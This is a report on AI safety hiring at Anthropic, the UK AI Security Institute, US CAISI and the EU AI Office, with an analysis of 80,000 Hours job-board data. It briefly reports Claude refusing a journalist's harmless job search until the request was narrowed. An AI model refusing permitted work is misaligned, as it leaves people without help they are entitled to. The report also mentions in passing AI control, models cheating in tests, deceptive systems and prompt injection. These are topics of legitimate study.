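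Most of these analyst jobs were new, and Anthropic seems to have planned them as a group. On the evening of 10 July, it published *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026), *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) within forty minutes. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) followed three days later. In August, the company added *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), a policy job on the weapons that the earlier titles had left out. Dividing the work by type of harm produces more postings than advertising several places for a general analyst, so some of the increase since 2023 comes from the way Anthropic writes its titles.

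Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) describes the duties most clearly. The analyst reads conversations between users and Claude and decides, often quickly, whether each is harmless research or a credible attempt to cause harm. If a conversation looks like a violation, the analyst investigates, documents the evidence and passes on urgent cases. The analyst also looks for patterns across cases, tells the policy team where the rules have gaps, and works with engineers to improve the automated systems that find suspicious conversations. Analysts share on-call duty and may have to read violent or sexual material.

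Judgement about the subject matters most because the same question can be innocent or dangerous. A student of nuclear engineering and a would-be bomb maker may both ask about enriching uranium, and a program that matches words will treat them alike. Anthropic therefore wanted someone who understood where the danger lies, for example in obtaining nuclear material. Too much caution can also block harmless requests. When Upstarts Media asked Claude to find jobs like the chemical weapons post at other companies, Claude refused until the journalists narrowed the question.

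Anthropic asked for only modest technical skills. Applicants had to have used AI tools to review content and build data dashboards, but SQL, a basic language for querying databases, was preferred rather than required. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* says "The work is not coding", which is nearly right, although the analyst would help design automated systems.

Anthropic required its weapons analyst to have a degree in physics or a nuclear subject, or relevant professional experience. The analyst also needed experience of trust and safety, content moderation or policy enforcement on a large platform, whereas expertise in nuclear security or non-proliferation was only preferred. The chemical weapons manager, by contrast, needed years of experience in weapons defence but none in content moderation. News reports tended to treat all these people as weapons experts,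 although Anthropic was recruiting from both content moderation and weapons defence.

Anthropic also sought fraud specialists. *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams*, from spring 2026, was for an expert on how scammers operate. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Fraud & Scams* required at least five years' experience and a deep knowledge of payment fraud. The analyst would define the types of fraud, break up organised rings, write instructions for contractors and calculate losses. Some of this work protects the public from scams run with Claude's help, and some presumably protects Anthropic from people who don't pay. Few researchers would call the latter AI safety, even though the job has the same team and title as the nuclear one.

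Anthropic offered the same salary, $245,000 to $285,000, to the fraud analyst, the nuclear analyst and the chemical weapons manager with a PhD. The shared range probably reflects Anthropic's internal grades, so it is weak evidence of which danger the company considers worst.

### Why the titles name the harm

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company has to name the exact harm in a job title to recruit the right candidates. This is believable, because a radiochemist at a national laboratory is unlikely to search for "safeguards analyst", which in the nuclear field could easily mean someone who checks that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. The spokesperson also said that the specialists test Anthropic's systems before a model is released, so their work isn't limited to catching misuse afterwards.

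Specific job titles also attract journalists. Axios mentioned criticism that Anthropic was too preoccupied with doom, and The Next Web interpreted the advertisements as the company's answer that it was spending real money on the risks it kept describing. But an advertisement costs much less than a salary, and the vacancies alone do not show how many of these specialists Anthropic hired. Axios also reported the company's statement that hundreds of its employees were dedicated to safety. That is a better indication of its commitment, but the company did not say which jobs it was counting.

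The Next Web's main objection was that the companies building dangerous capabilities also decide how to restrain them, in a country with no comprehensive AI safety law. The nuclear posting supports this, since the analyst enforces Anthropic's own usage policy and the partners listed are all internal teams. The Next Web was less convincing when it linked the problem to the fact that under 1% of AI PhDs enter government, because these jobs don't call for an AI PhD. The people Anthropic wanted for chemical weapons work were often already in public service or close to it. If companies outbid governments for them, public agencies that already lack AI expertise could lose weapons expertise too.

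Silicon Canals objected to the contrast between hiring experts to prevent catastrophic misuse and supplying AI to the military. Anthropic had broken with the US Defense Department early in 2026 over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Axios noted, so it had some concern for how governments used its models. But the specialist postings concern customers who break Anthropic's rules, so they don't help in judging uses the company has agreed to.

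A more basic worry is that the product creates the need for the job. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) compared weapons to coding and translation, where AI has already made difficult tasks easy for beginners. 80,000 Hours warned readers that the leading companies were "gambling with our future". It advised them to take a safety job at one only if they had a confident case for its impact and had discussed it with others. Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that someone must do this work for as long as such models exist. Neither side disputes that the work is useful, but they disagree about whether it makes the rest of the company's activity acceptable.

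### Fellows and residents

Anthropic has also recruited people from outside machine learning to do research, mostly through temporary programmes. The Fellows programme pays $3,850 a week for four months, or about $200,000 a year, and gives each fellow an Anthropic mentor. More than 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. Their projects include Petri, a tool for auditing models, and a study of how one model can pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data. The programme began with AI safety and later spread to other teams. By January 2026 Anthropic included AI welfare among its research areas, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. Another fellowship project used AI agents to find $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts, which is closer to the cyber specialists' work than to alignment.

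In October 2026 Anthropic was recruiting philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy scholars for a position called *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*. They would earn $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, up to two and a half times as much as the other fellows. Their main task would be to test and improve Claude's reasoning in their own subjects, for instance by writing hard ethics cases for it to work through. AI safety is one of several subjects that might benefit. A philosopher in this fellowship might spend the four months making Claude better at philosophy, whereas the ethicist in Google DeepMind's HEART team was supposed to study which values an AI system should follow.

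The Residency, which closed to applications on 22 November 2026, was for more senior people. Anthropic wanted professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and very experienced engineers looking to move into AI safety. They did not need a background in machine learning. Residencies would last six weeks to six months and pay $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or roughly $40,000 to $58,000 for the shortest placement. Potential mentors included Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment methods and used to work at MIRI.

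An older version of the programme, described in Anthropic's *Resident*, which was online in April 2024, offered residencies of six to twelve months. The company welcomed people from other fields, but applicants had to understand the basics of deep learning and be able to put them into code. In 2026 it instead promised to teach residents what they needed, with time set aside for private study.

Anthropic explained the change by arguing that, as its models improve, researchers contribute most by choosing good questions and planning how to pursue them, which senior people in other sciences can often do already. Five years earlier, Jones had described all of the company's research as a matter of writing good code. Google DeepMind's decision to allow coding agents in its interviews also suggests that writing code unaided matters less than it did.

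Anthropic accepts both residents and weapons specialists without machine learning experience. It expects a chemist hired for their knowledge of chemical weapons to keep using that knowledge, whereas it pays a physicist in the Residency, at a higher annual rate, to leave physics and become an AI researcher. Anthropic still wants technical skill. The British version of the Residency, which Anthropic (2026) advertised at £265,000 to £375,000, requires people who can put ideas into practice quickly, and applicants take a technical assessment before anyone discusses research with them.

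## Government postings: safety institutes and the move towards security

In 2021, Redwood Research estimated that no one in government worked on alignment because of existential risk. The UK government began looking for such people in 2023. That June, it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe.

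Hogarth's first call for staff was a Twitter thread, preserved in the forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. He wanted to hear from any "AI specialist or safety researcher" who would help to "build out state capacity in AI safety", and said he had £100 million to spend. The thread gave no job title, duties or salary, and applicants filled in an online form.

When Hogarth arrived, the department that housed the taskforce employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, a PhD student who had paused his studies. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as it was now called, said in its first progress report that it had increased the team's combined experience from three years to more than fifty in eleven weeks. It hoped to make the team about ten times larger again. National security was part of the project from its first months. The report's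 main examples of danger were AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center.

More conventional vacancies followed that autumn. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported two on LinkedIn, for a senior research engineer and a senior software engineer. The research engineer needed excellent knowledge of how to train, adapt or test large models, and had to care about the long-term implications of the work.

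### The AI Safety Institute's first teams

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In January 2024 it listed ten roles, three of them for people to build new research teams. One team would test whether models could help novice hackers, another would look for abilities that might let a model escape human control, and the third would try to get past the protections on released models. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

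By June 2024 the AI Safety Institute had enough teams to hire researchers without saying which one they would join. In a general posting (AI Safety Institute, 2024), it asked for experience in machine learning or computer security, knowledge of statistics and a good understanding of large language models. A PhD was desirable but not required. Applicants also needed curiosity about "the security implications of this technology". The institute added "security" to its name eight months later.

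The table compares the teams in that posting with those in later ones.

| Concern | June 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Chem/bio | Chem/Bio |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber misuse | Cyber and Autonomous Systems |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Cyber and Autonomous Systems; Alignment; Control; Alignment Red Team |
| Protections on models | Safeguards | Safeguards (2025) |
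| Effects on people and society | Societal impacts, including "unequal outcomes" | Societal Impacts, including crime; Human Influence |
| Salary | £65,000–£135,000 | £65,000–£145,000 |

### Did the work change with the name?

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that its work "won't change". The same press release announced a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications.

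Kyle's examples of those risks were all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Someone who read only his announcement could have concluded that the institute was giving up its work on AI systems that pursue their own aims.

The job postings show otherwise. Within days of the renaming, a posting for the AI Security Institute's Societal Impacts team had a new introduction that repeated most of Kyle's list and added "the possibility of loss of control". By June 2025 AISI (the institute's abbreviation under both names) was recruiting for an "exciting new team" on alignment, which would look for ways to stop models from trying to cause harm on their own initiative. A sister team would work on AI control, as Redwood Research does. Geoffrey Irving, who had wanted social scientists at OpenAI and cognitive scientists at DeepMind, led the alignment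 research. His new team included complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems require.

Recruitment for this kind of work continued into 2026. In February the AI Security Institute was recruiting researchers to model specific ways of losing control of AI, such as a deceptive system operating inside the company that built it. In June it advertised a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role on a Model Transparency team, to do interpretability research and study misalignment. The postings give no staff numbers or budgets, but they are hard to reconcile with a retreat from alignment.

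Research on social harms did become narrower. In June 2024 the societal impacts team's subjects were trust in information, psychological and cognitive wellbeing, and unequal outcomes. The February 2025 posting kept trust in information and psychological wellbeing, dropped unequal outcomes, and added criminal activity and "malicious social engineering", which means manipulating people into giving up money or secrets. The list was much the same sixteen months later, in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* posting for Societal Impacts.

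It is less clear that the renaming caused this. The February posting had a new introduction, but further down it still called the employer "The AI Safety Institute research unit", so somebody had probably updated only the standard opening. If so, the team had chosen its narrower list of topics before Kyle spoke. The 2024 list was also a one-line summary in a general advertisement, and the team may never have done much work on inequality. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope. That is a fair reading of the press release, which ruled out a subject the institute could previously have studied, but the postings suggest that the institute was already doing little research on bias.

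The clearest case of a change in wording alone is the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, from April 2026. It describes the institute as the first state-backed organisation "dedicated to advancing AI security for the public interest", where in 2024 the institute had written "focused on advancing AI safety for the public interest". The later posting also highlights what had been built "in just one year". The institute was well over two years old by then, so somebody seems to have reused an old paragraph and replaced "safety" with "security".

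Some job sites were slow to adopt even the new name. A copy of a *Research Scientist* posting from May 2025, for a team that adapts models to bring out their full abilities before testing, still lists the employer as the AI Safety Institute. A search by employer name would therefore misdate the renaming and might count one organisation as two.

In a larger change that had little to do with its renaming, the AI Security Institute, which was set up to measure dangers, seems to have begun trying to remove them as well. In an essay on the institute's website, a researcher who joined in April 2024 recalled that most technical work at that time was testing models for worrying capabilities and testing their safeguards. The researcher later spent most of their time on safety cases for loss of control. In 2025, the alignment, control and safeguards teams belonged to a "Solutions Group", which also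 suggests this change.

Cyber misuse and autonomous systems, which were separate workstreams in 2024, also came to share a team. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, still online in November 2026, covers both, along with AI that does AI research. Combining them makes practical sense because a model that can work its way through a company's network is dangerous whether a criminal directs it or it acts without direction, and the same test can measure the ability in both cases. The team builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack, and tests companies' models before release. It also investigates odd behaviour, such as models that cheat in the tests. It wants cyber security experts and software engineers of any seniority.

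### Eight openings in October 2026

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings on its main job board. Four were expressions of interest.

| Team | Role | Vacancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Human Influence | Engineering lead | Yes |
| Chem/Bio | Senior software engineer | Yes |
| Alignment | Workstream lead, agentic AI risk modelling and mitigations | Yes |
| Red Team | Research engineer or scientist, alignment red team | Yes |
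| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | General | Expression of interest |
| Core Technology | General | Expression of interest |
| Research Unit | Next-generation agentic controls and forensics | Expression of interest |
| Whole institute | Research director | Expression of interest |

Two of the four real vacancies were in alignment and none was in the cyber team, although cyberattacks are among the first risks the AI Security Institute mentions. With so few vacancies, this pattern means very little. The Human Influence team, which the institute says studies when, why and how AI systems influence people's attitudes, had as many vacancies as the chemical and biological weapons team.

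The expressions of interest seem to vary in how close they are to real jobs. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for agentic controls sought people with ideas for investigating how AI agents might misbehave more than a year in the future, if those ideas did not fit any existing workstream. The institute promised only to get in touch "should a role arise" there or in a related government team. The posting is good evidence that the institute expected a problem and had no programme for it yet. The research director entry may be closer to a real job, since by November the institute's website described Yarin Gal as its former research director.

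The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, may also undercount openings, because the institute has used a second job board, where *Expression of Interest- Red Team* appeared. In November, the careers page showed no open technical roles, only a job running the office's own technology. The institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff.

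### The American institute loses "safety" altogether

Under President Biden, the United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In December 2025 CAISI published a call for expressions of interest from software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, biologists and measurement specialists. In the call, CAISI described itself as industry's main point of contact in government for testing advanced AI. It said President Trump's AI Action Plan had given it seventeen tasks, including research on AI security, national security evaluations, voluntary standards and analysis of global competition in AI. The call does not mention AI safety,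 alignment or loss of control.

Much of CAISI's testing resembles the UK institute's. Both evaluate what models can do in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and both work with companies before they release a model. But CAISI's Agent Security team was also hiring people to find weaknesses in AI agents themselves, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The UK institute mostly uses "security" to mean protecting the country from what AI can do, so a keyword search for "AI security" would find both kinds of work.

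The British government had ruled out bias as a focus, but in the US, CAISI listed a project to measure "foreign political bias in models" alongside its assessments of US and foreign capabilities. That project has little in common with ethics research on bias in hiring software.

CAISI began recruiting for specific roles in early February 2026. Its Frontier Assessment team wanted people to compare American and foreign models, track how AI was spreading and brief officials. Other postings were for someone to research AI systems in real-world settings, a social scientist to manage partnerships with AI companies, and an expert to test biological AI models. NIST's *AI Standards Architect* was for someone to draft technical guidelines. These postings all date from after the renaming, so they show what CAISI became but not how much it changed. The emphasis on standards and measurement, for example,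 would have suited NIST under any administration.

### Lawyers and specialists at the EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act, which lets it demand documents from AI companies, order them to correct problems and fine them. It therefore needs people who can build a legal case as well as people who can test a model.

ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024) reported the office's first calls, on 7 March 2024, for technology specialists and administrative assistants. The specialists could be research scientists, computer scientists, engineers or hardware experts with proven experience in AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, they would analyse risks from general-purpose models and investigate possible breaches of the law in teams with other professions.

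Lawyers and policy staff soon outnumbered technology specialists in the advertisements. In July 2024 the European Commission, which runs the European AI Office, asked national governments to lend it six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists. The Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) announced two more calls that December.

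The most detailed call came in summer 2026. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimated about 40 jobs during 2027 for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Legal officers needed experience in EU digital law, competition law or product safety law. Many recruits would join a unit still called AI Safety.

The Commission listed ten kinds of expertise for technology specialists. One was "AI safety", which included interpretability, alignment, model testing and defences against misuse. Another was "AI security", which included protecting model files from theft. Others covered social research on the risks and benefits of AI, auditing, and particular dangers, including CBRN weapons, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The call therefore covers all five concerns in this history. Its breadth comes from the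 AI Act, which protects health, safety and fundamental rights together, so it is weak evidence that European specialists had settled their disagreements about what AI safety includes.

### How government rules shape a posting

Governments have less freedom than companies to raise their offers to researchers. The UK taskforce admitted in 2023 that it "can't compete on compensation" and would have to rely on its mission to attract them.

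The UK institute raised pay by adding a large allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists a base salary of £35,720 to £68,770 and a total of £65,000 to £135,000. More than two years later, the lowest total was still £65,000 and the same senior grade still stopped at £135,000, although the institute had added a higher grade at £145,000. Base salaries had risen in the meantime. Between June and November 2026, the base for the most junior grade rose by exactly £1,000 and the allowance fell by the same amount. Even the lowest pay in Anthropic's British residency is far above the pay for the institute's highest grade.

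The allowance depends on whether the institute classes a job as technical. Jobsgopublic's *Head Cyber and Autonomous Systems* offered £105,000, a base of £58,040 plus an allowance of £46,960. The AI Security Institute's *AI Risk Analysis Lead* started from the same base but rose only to £64,995. The first job qualified for a scheme that exists because technical staff have better offers elsewhere, so the difference in pay does not show that the institute valued cyber research more than risk analysis.

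European pay scales are stricter. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that salaries in 2025 ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, and that hiring was so slow that applicants took other jobs while they waited. The AI Safety unit still had no head more than a year after the office opened. A vacancy that stays open this long can look like a sign of strong demand when it is caused by the terms on offer.

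Nationality rules also limit who can apply. The AI Office takes only EU citizens, and Transformer's sources described informal pressure to balance hiring across the 27 member states. CAISI's February 2026 hiring round was for US citizens. The UK institute became more open to foreign applicants. In the 2024 software posting, DSIT would not sponsor visas and suggested that ineligible candidates might come on loan from another employer. By November 2026, the institute could hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but policy and operations staff still had to meet the civil service's rules.

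Secret work is an exception. For a *Research Scientist* job on chemical and biological risks, the institute restricted the nationalities it would accept and required Developed Vetting, the UK's highest common level of security clearance, which usually requires at least ten years' residence in the country. These rules could exclude the best candidate, such as an American biosecurity expert. For that reason alone, these posts are likely to stay open longer than others, so any count of open vacancies would overstate chemical and biological work.

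American hiring rules produce stranger postings. CAISI used a special authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, which let it skip the usual ranking of applicants, but its Frontier Assessment posting still belongs to the federal occupational series for information technology. Applicants had to show IT-related experience of attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving, and could not use their education to qualify. CAISI's biology posting has the same four requirements and also requires research experience with biological AI models. A labour economist who sorted jobs by occupational code would therefore group this biology job with jobs running government computer systems.

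CAISI also limited CVs to two pages and asked applicants to certify that they had not used AI to answer four written questions, whereas Google DeepMind let candidates use AI in coding interviews. CAISI wanted people "passionate about the ideals of our American republic" and committed to making the federal government more efficient. This language presumably comes from the administration's general hiring policy, so it is not evidence about the research.

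Legal powers affect which professions a government needs. The UK institute and CAISI test models largely with companies' voluntary cooperation, so they can hire mostly researchers and engineers. The AI Office has to collect evidence, meet deadlines and give companies a fair procedure, so it would need lawyers and paralegals even if it agreed with the other two bodies about the risks.

The Commission called its 2026 notice an expression of interest and reserved the right to cancel the recruitment, because the EU had not yet agreed on the funding for 2027. Applicants would go into a database and might have to pass a multiple-choice test before anyone offered them a job. But the notice came with an estimate of 40 posts, which makes it much better evidence of planned hiring than the UK institute's open-ended invitations.

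Elections can change an employer's name and purpose while a posting is still open. DSIT advertised its software engineering job thirteen days before the July 2024 election that brought Labour to power, and kept it open until December. DSIT's policy paper *AI Safety Institute* is now labelled as a publication of the Conservative government. By early 2025 the institute's mission had changed from minimising surprise to understanding "the safety of advanced AI systems", and the AI Security Institute's current page on the government website refers instead to "the risks posed by advanced AI". That page places the institute in the Cabinet Office, but in November 2026 the institute's own careers page still said applicants would be joining DSIT.

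## Counts from the 80,000 Hours job board

A job board with thousands of listings gives a better estimate of the share of AI safety jobs that involve policy, engineering or security than the postings of a dozen or so employers. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours runs such a board for people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. It has ranked catastrophic risks from AI first among those problems since 2016.

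The job board's staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and take suggestions from experts and readers. If they already know the employer and the type of job, they normally look at the details for less than a minute. They spend longer on unfamiliar employers and sometimes consult outside experts. They also give each job skill tags, such as "research" or "policy", that readers can search by.

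A listing means that 80,000 Hours recommends the job, not the employer. It lists some jobs mainly because they teach useful skills for a later career. 80,000 Hours warns that it probably misses jobs at new organisations, outside the US and UK, and at large organisations with too many vacancies to sort through. It also says that the number of listings in an area does not reflect how important it thinks the area is.

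The front page of the 80,000 Hours job board describes its jobs as "Handpicked". Because a person has looked at every posting, the board can include a chemical weapons job that a search for "AI safety" would miss. But that person was looking for jobs that 80,000 Hours believes in, so the organization's opinions affect every total.

### Growth and experience levels

The board posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. The number rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a new high in January 2025. Nonprofits offered the most jobs, although companies and governments both briefly overtook them in early 2024.

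Some of this growth must be real, since the British taskforce, the EU AI Office and several of the nonprofits began hiring in those two years. But 80,000 Hours admits that it also got better at finding jobs. The figures for policy are especially hard to interpret. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024. 80,000 Hours points out that this coincided with its decision to put AI governance and policy at the top of its career rankings. Staff who had just decided that policy was the best career would probably look harder for policy jobs. Governments were also starting to recruit at the time, and it's impossible to tell from the board's figures how much of the rise came from new jobs and how much from a more thorough search.

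Most of the AI jobs were for people with one to four years' experience (which the board calls junior) or five to nine years' (mid-career). These two groups also grew the most. The board had fewer jobs for senior people and beginners. 80,000 Hours thinks the senior figure is too low, because employers often tell it they would love to hire very experienced people but may not advertise those jobs.

Nobody has measured how many jobs the board misses in this way. *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects forum discussions involving Barnes, the board's manager, includes an estimate that more than 80% of senior hires at effective altruism organisations happen without a public posting. The estimate is probably Barnes's own. It is an impression rather than a count, and AI companies may hire differently.

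80,000 Hours also helps employers find people privately. De Santis reports in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that its headhunting team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter. The service had helped to place only a little over 40 people since 2025, so a search often doesn't lead to a hire. The number of searches is still large compared with the roughly 100 AI jobs the board was posting each month, and some were presumably for jobs that employers never advertised.

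### Skills in 3,654 postings

In 2026 a fellow on the Astra Fellowship, an AI safety programme, obtained the board's records from Barnes and analysed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. The postings came from 540 organisations, most of which the fellow had never heard of.

The analyst counted how often each skill tag appeared, which tags appeared together, and how the tags differed between types of employer. Claude helped with the spreadsheets but misclassified many private companies as nonprofits, so the analyst sorted the organisations using simple rules. The AI companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. An organisation counted as academic if its name contained a word like "university" or "college". The analyst identified public institutions by name or from personal knowledge, and compiled a list of 53 nonprofits with Claude's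 help.

| Skill tag | All postings (3,654) | AI companies (645) | Public institutions (386) | Nonprofits (440) | Universities (229) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43.0% | 37.1% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 85.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14.0% | 54.9% | 29.8% | 22.3% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | 23.6% | – | – |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | – | – | 19.7% |
| Outreach | 6.9% | – | – | 20.9% | – |

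A dash means the analyst gave no figure, usually because the skill was not among the most common for that type of employer. Operations appeared in 19.2% of all postings and management in 14%. Legal and financial skills each appeared in 1.2%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a posting could have two or three tags, and the average was about 1.6.

Until mid-2024 the board had no separate tag for strategy and put strategy jobs under operations. The true figure for operations may therefore be nearer 15%, though this is a rough estimate from Claude that the analyst did not consider very reliable.

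The analyst did not report how many postings came before and after this change, but the strategy tag's share of postings can be used to estimate both totals. The tag appeared in 298 postings after 1 June 2024, or 12.2% of the postings from that date on, so there must have been about 2,440 postings after that date and about 1,210 before it. That is about 83 a month in the first fifteen months and 115 a month in the following twenty-one. The board therefore kept growing after 2024, but much more slowly than in its first big jump.

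The four types of employer account for only 1,700 postings. The other 1,954, more than half, came from organisations that fitted none of the analyst's rules, including many small companies. The table is therefore good evidence about six AI companies and a few dozen nonprofits, but weak evidence about a large part of the field. The analyst also published only one total for the whole three years, so the study cannot show whether demand for any skill rose or fell between 2023 and 2026.

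The analyst left expressions of interest in the data, believing there were very few, but there may have been more. The UK AI Security Institute supplied 215 of the 3,654 postings, and half of the openings on its main job board in October 2026 were expressions of interest, though 80,000 Hours may not have listed openings of that kind.

### One institute and the public sector

Those 215 postings are more than half of the 386 from public institutions. Policy seems to be wanted in 54.9% of public-sector jobs, but the figure changes a lot when the British institute is excluded.

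| Employer | Postings | Policy | Research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public institutions | 386 | 54.9% | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 39.1% | 54.4% | 33.0% |
| All the others | 171 | 74.9% | 40.4% | 11.7% |

Outside the institute, 128 of 171 postings (about 75%) had the policy tag, and only 20 had the software engineering tag. The average of 54.9% represents neither group well because it combines an organisation that tests AI models itself with departments and regulators that mostly do not.

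Software engineering skills were required for 91 (23.6%) of the government AI safety jobs, but 71 of those 91 were at one institute, leaving only 20 for engineers applying to other government employers. If that institute stopped hiring, most of the public-sector jobs for engineers on this board would disappear, while applicants with a policy background would hardly be affected. Engineers and policy applicants are therefore not really in the same labour market, even when both are looking for government jobs in AI safety.

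The institute's name could also mislead anyone searching for security jobs, since "security" there mostly means national security. Information security was not among the three most common skills in public institutions, although this institute dominates the group.

### Six companies and information security

The share of postings tagged information security also depends on a few employers. The tag appeared in 683 postings, or 18.7%, but 314 of those came from the six AI companies. Without these companies, the share falls to 12.3%, or 369 of 3,009 postings.

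Excluding the companies changed the shares of the other main skills less. Research rose from 43% to 44.3% and policy from 24.4% to 26.6%, while software engineering fell from 20.7% to 16.8%. Anthropic posted 253 of the companies' 645 jobs but did not distort the result, since information security appeared in 45.5% of its postings and about 51% of those from the other five companies.

The companies have reason to hire security staff because they own models worth stealing. Few nonprofits have anything comparable to protect. Nearly half of the relevant jobs for someone trained in security are at six employers, so advice that "AI safety needs security people" is mainly advice to apply to those six.

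The information security tag also seems to cover different work at universities than at AI companies. At universities, 32 of the 45 postings with the tag also had the research tag. At the companies, 52 of 314 did, and 129 had the software engineering tag. Universities were apparently looking for people to study security, while the companies wanted people to build and run it. This helps answer whether information security has merged with the rest of AI safety. The board put the two in one category, but most company postings for security did not ask for research as a main skill.

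The research tag was common at every type of employer, but it too covers different occupations. It includes people who study export controls and people who train neural networks, who could rarely do each other's jobs. About a quarter of the postings with the research tag also had the policy tag, and slightly fewer had the software engineering tag.

The most surprising figure, that the AI companies wanted information security more often than research, should be read with care because 80,000 Hours did not list all of the companies' jobs. In March 2026 it listed 38 at Anthropic, which was advertising several hundred. If, for example, a company advertised ten security jobs, ten safety research jobs and eighty others, security would make up 10% of its vacancies but 50% of its listings on a board that accepted only the security and safety jobs. The board's rules for accepting jobs therefore matter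 as much as its tags. Its users argued about those rules publicly and at length in 2024.

### Which OpenAI jobs counted as safety

In the first part of the three years, the board accepted a wider range of jobs at AI companies. In May 2023 Remmelt, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, complained to 80,000 Hours about listings at OpenAI and Anthropic that had no obvious connection with safety, including IT support, product management and prompt engineering. 80,000 Hours removed one listing then and another after Remmelt complained publicly in February 2024, but Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours defended the general approach. He wrote that joining such a company could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs.

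The board had also faced criticism for seeming to present every listing as a direct way to do good. Yonatan Cale considered that complaint mostly resolved by September 2023, after changes to the board. The argument about AI companies lasted longer.

Around June 2024, after news stories about OpenAI's safety work, the board limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety roles, a small percentage of the jobs OpenAI was advertising. The following month, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the board should go further and drop the company altogether.

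Raemon's case was about trust in OpenAI. According to Raemon, the company had given its Superalignment team far less computing power than it had promised. It had also used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it or disclosing that the agreements existed, so outsiders could not take their silence as reassurance. Helen Toner, a former board member, had said that Sam Altman withheld information from the board. Several safety researchers had left, and some had said publicly that they no longer expected the company to behave responsibly.

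Raemon accepted that a few people might still do good at OpenAI. They would need to understand the company's internal politics and resist pressure to help with its products. Raemon thought a job board was a poor way to find such people, because it sends a short advertisement to thousands of readers who know little about the employer.

Barnes replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he no longer trusted it to put safety first, but he defended the remaining listings. He argued that even a reckless company would not want competitors to get its models, so its security staff would probably be doing useful work, and the world was better off if the models did not leak. He also argued that talented people could do important safety research there, even if they had little power and came second to the people making the models more capable.

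Raemon was more willing to accept the security jobs than the research ones, and asked how 80,000 Hours would recognise a job that was safety in name only. OpenAI was then advertising for an alignment researcher who wanted to "push the frontiers of what state-of-the-art language models can accomplish". Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that this job was closer to ordinary research on making models more capable, with a few words about alignment added.

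Barnes answered that he had been moving towards judging OpenAI's jobs by team. He was happy to list jobs on Alignment Science because its stated purpose was to make AI systems follow human intent when people could no longer supervise them directly. He also approved of Preparedness. Safety Systems was harder to judge because its safety work might blend into product work, and he thought the board should perhaps list fewer of its jobs. He already left out some OpenAI jobs that sounded like safety work because he was not confident they were safety work.

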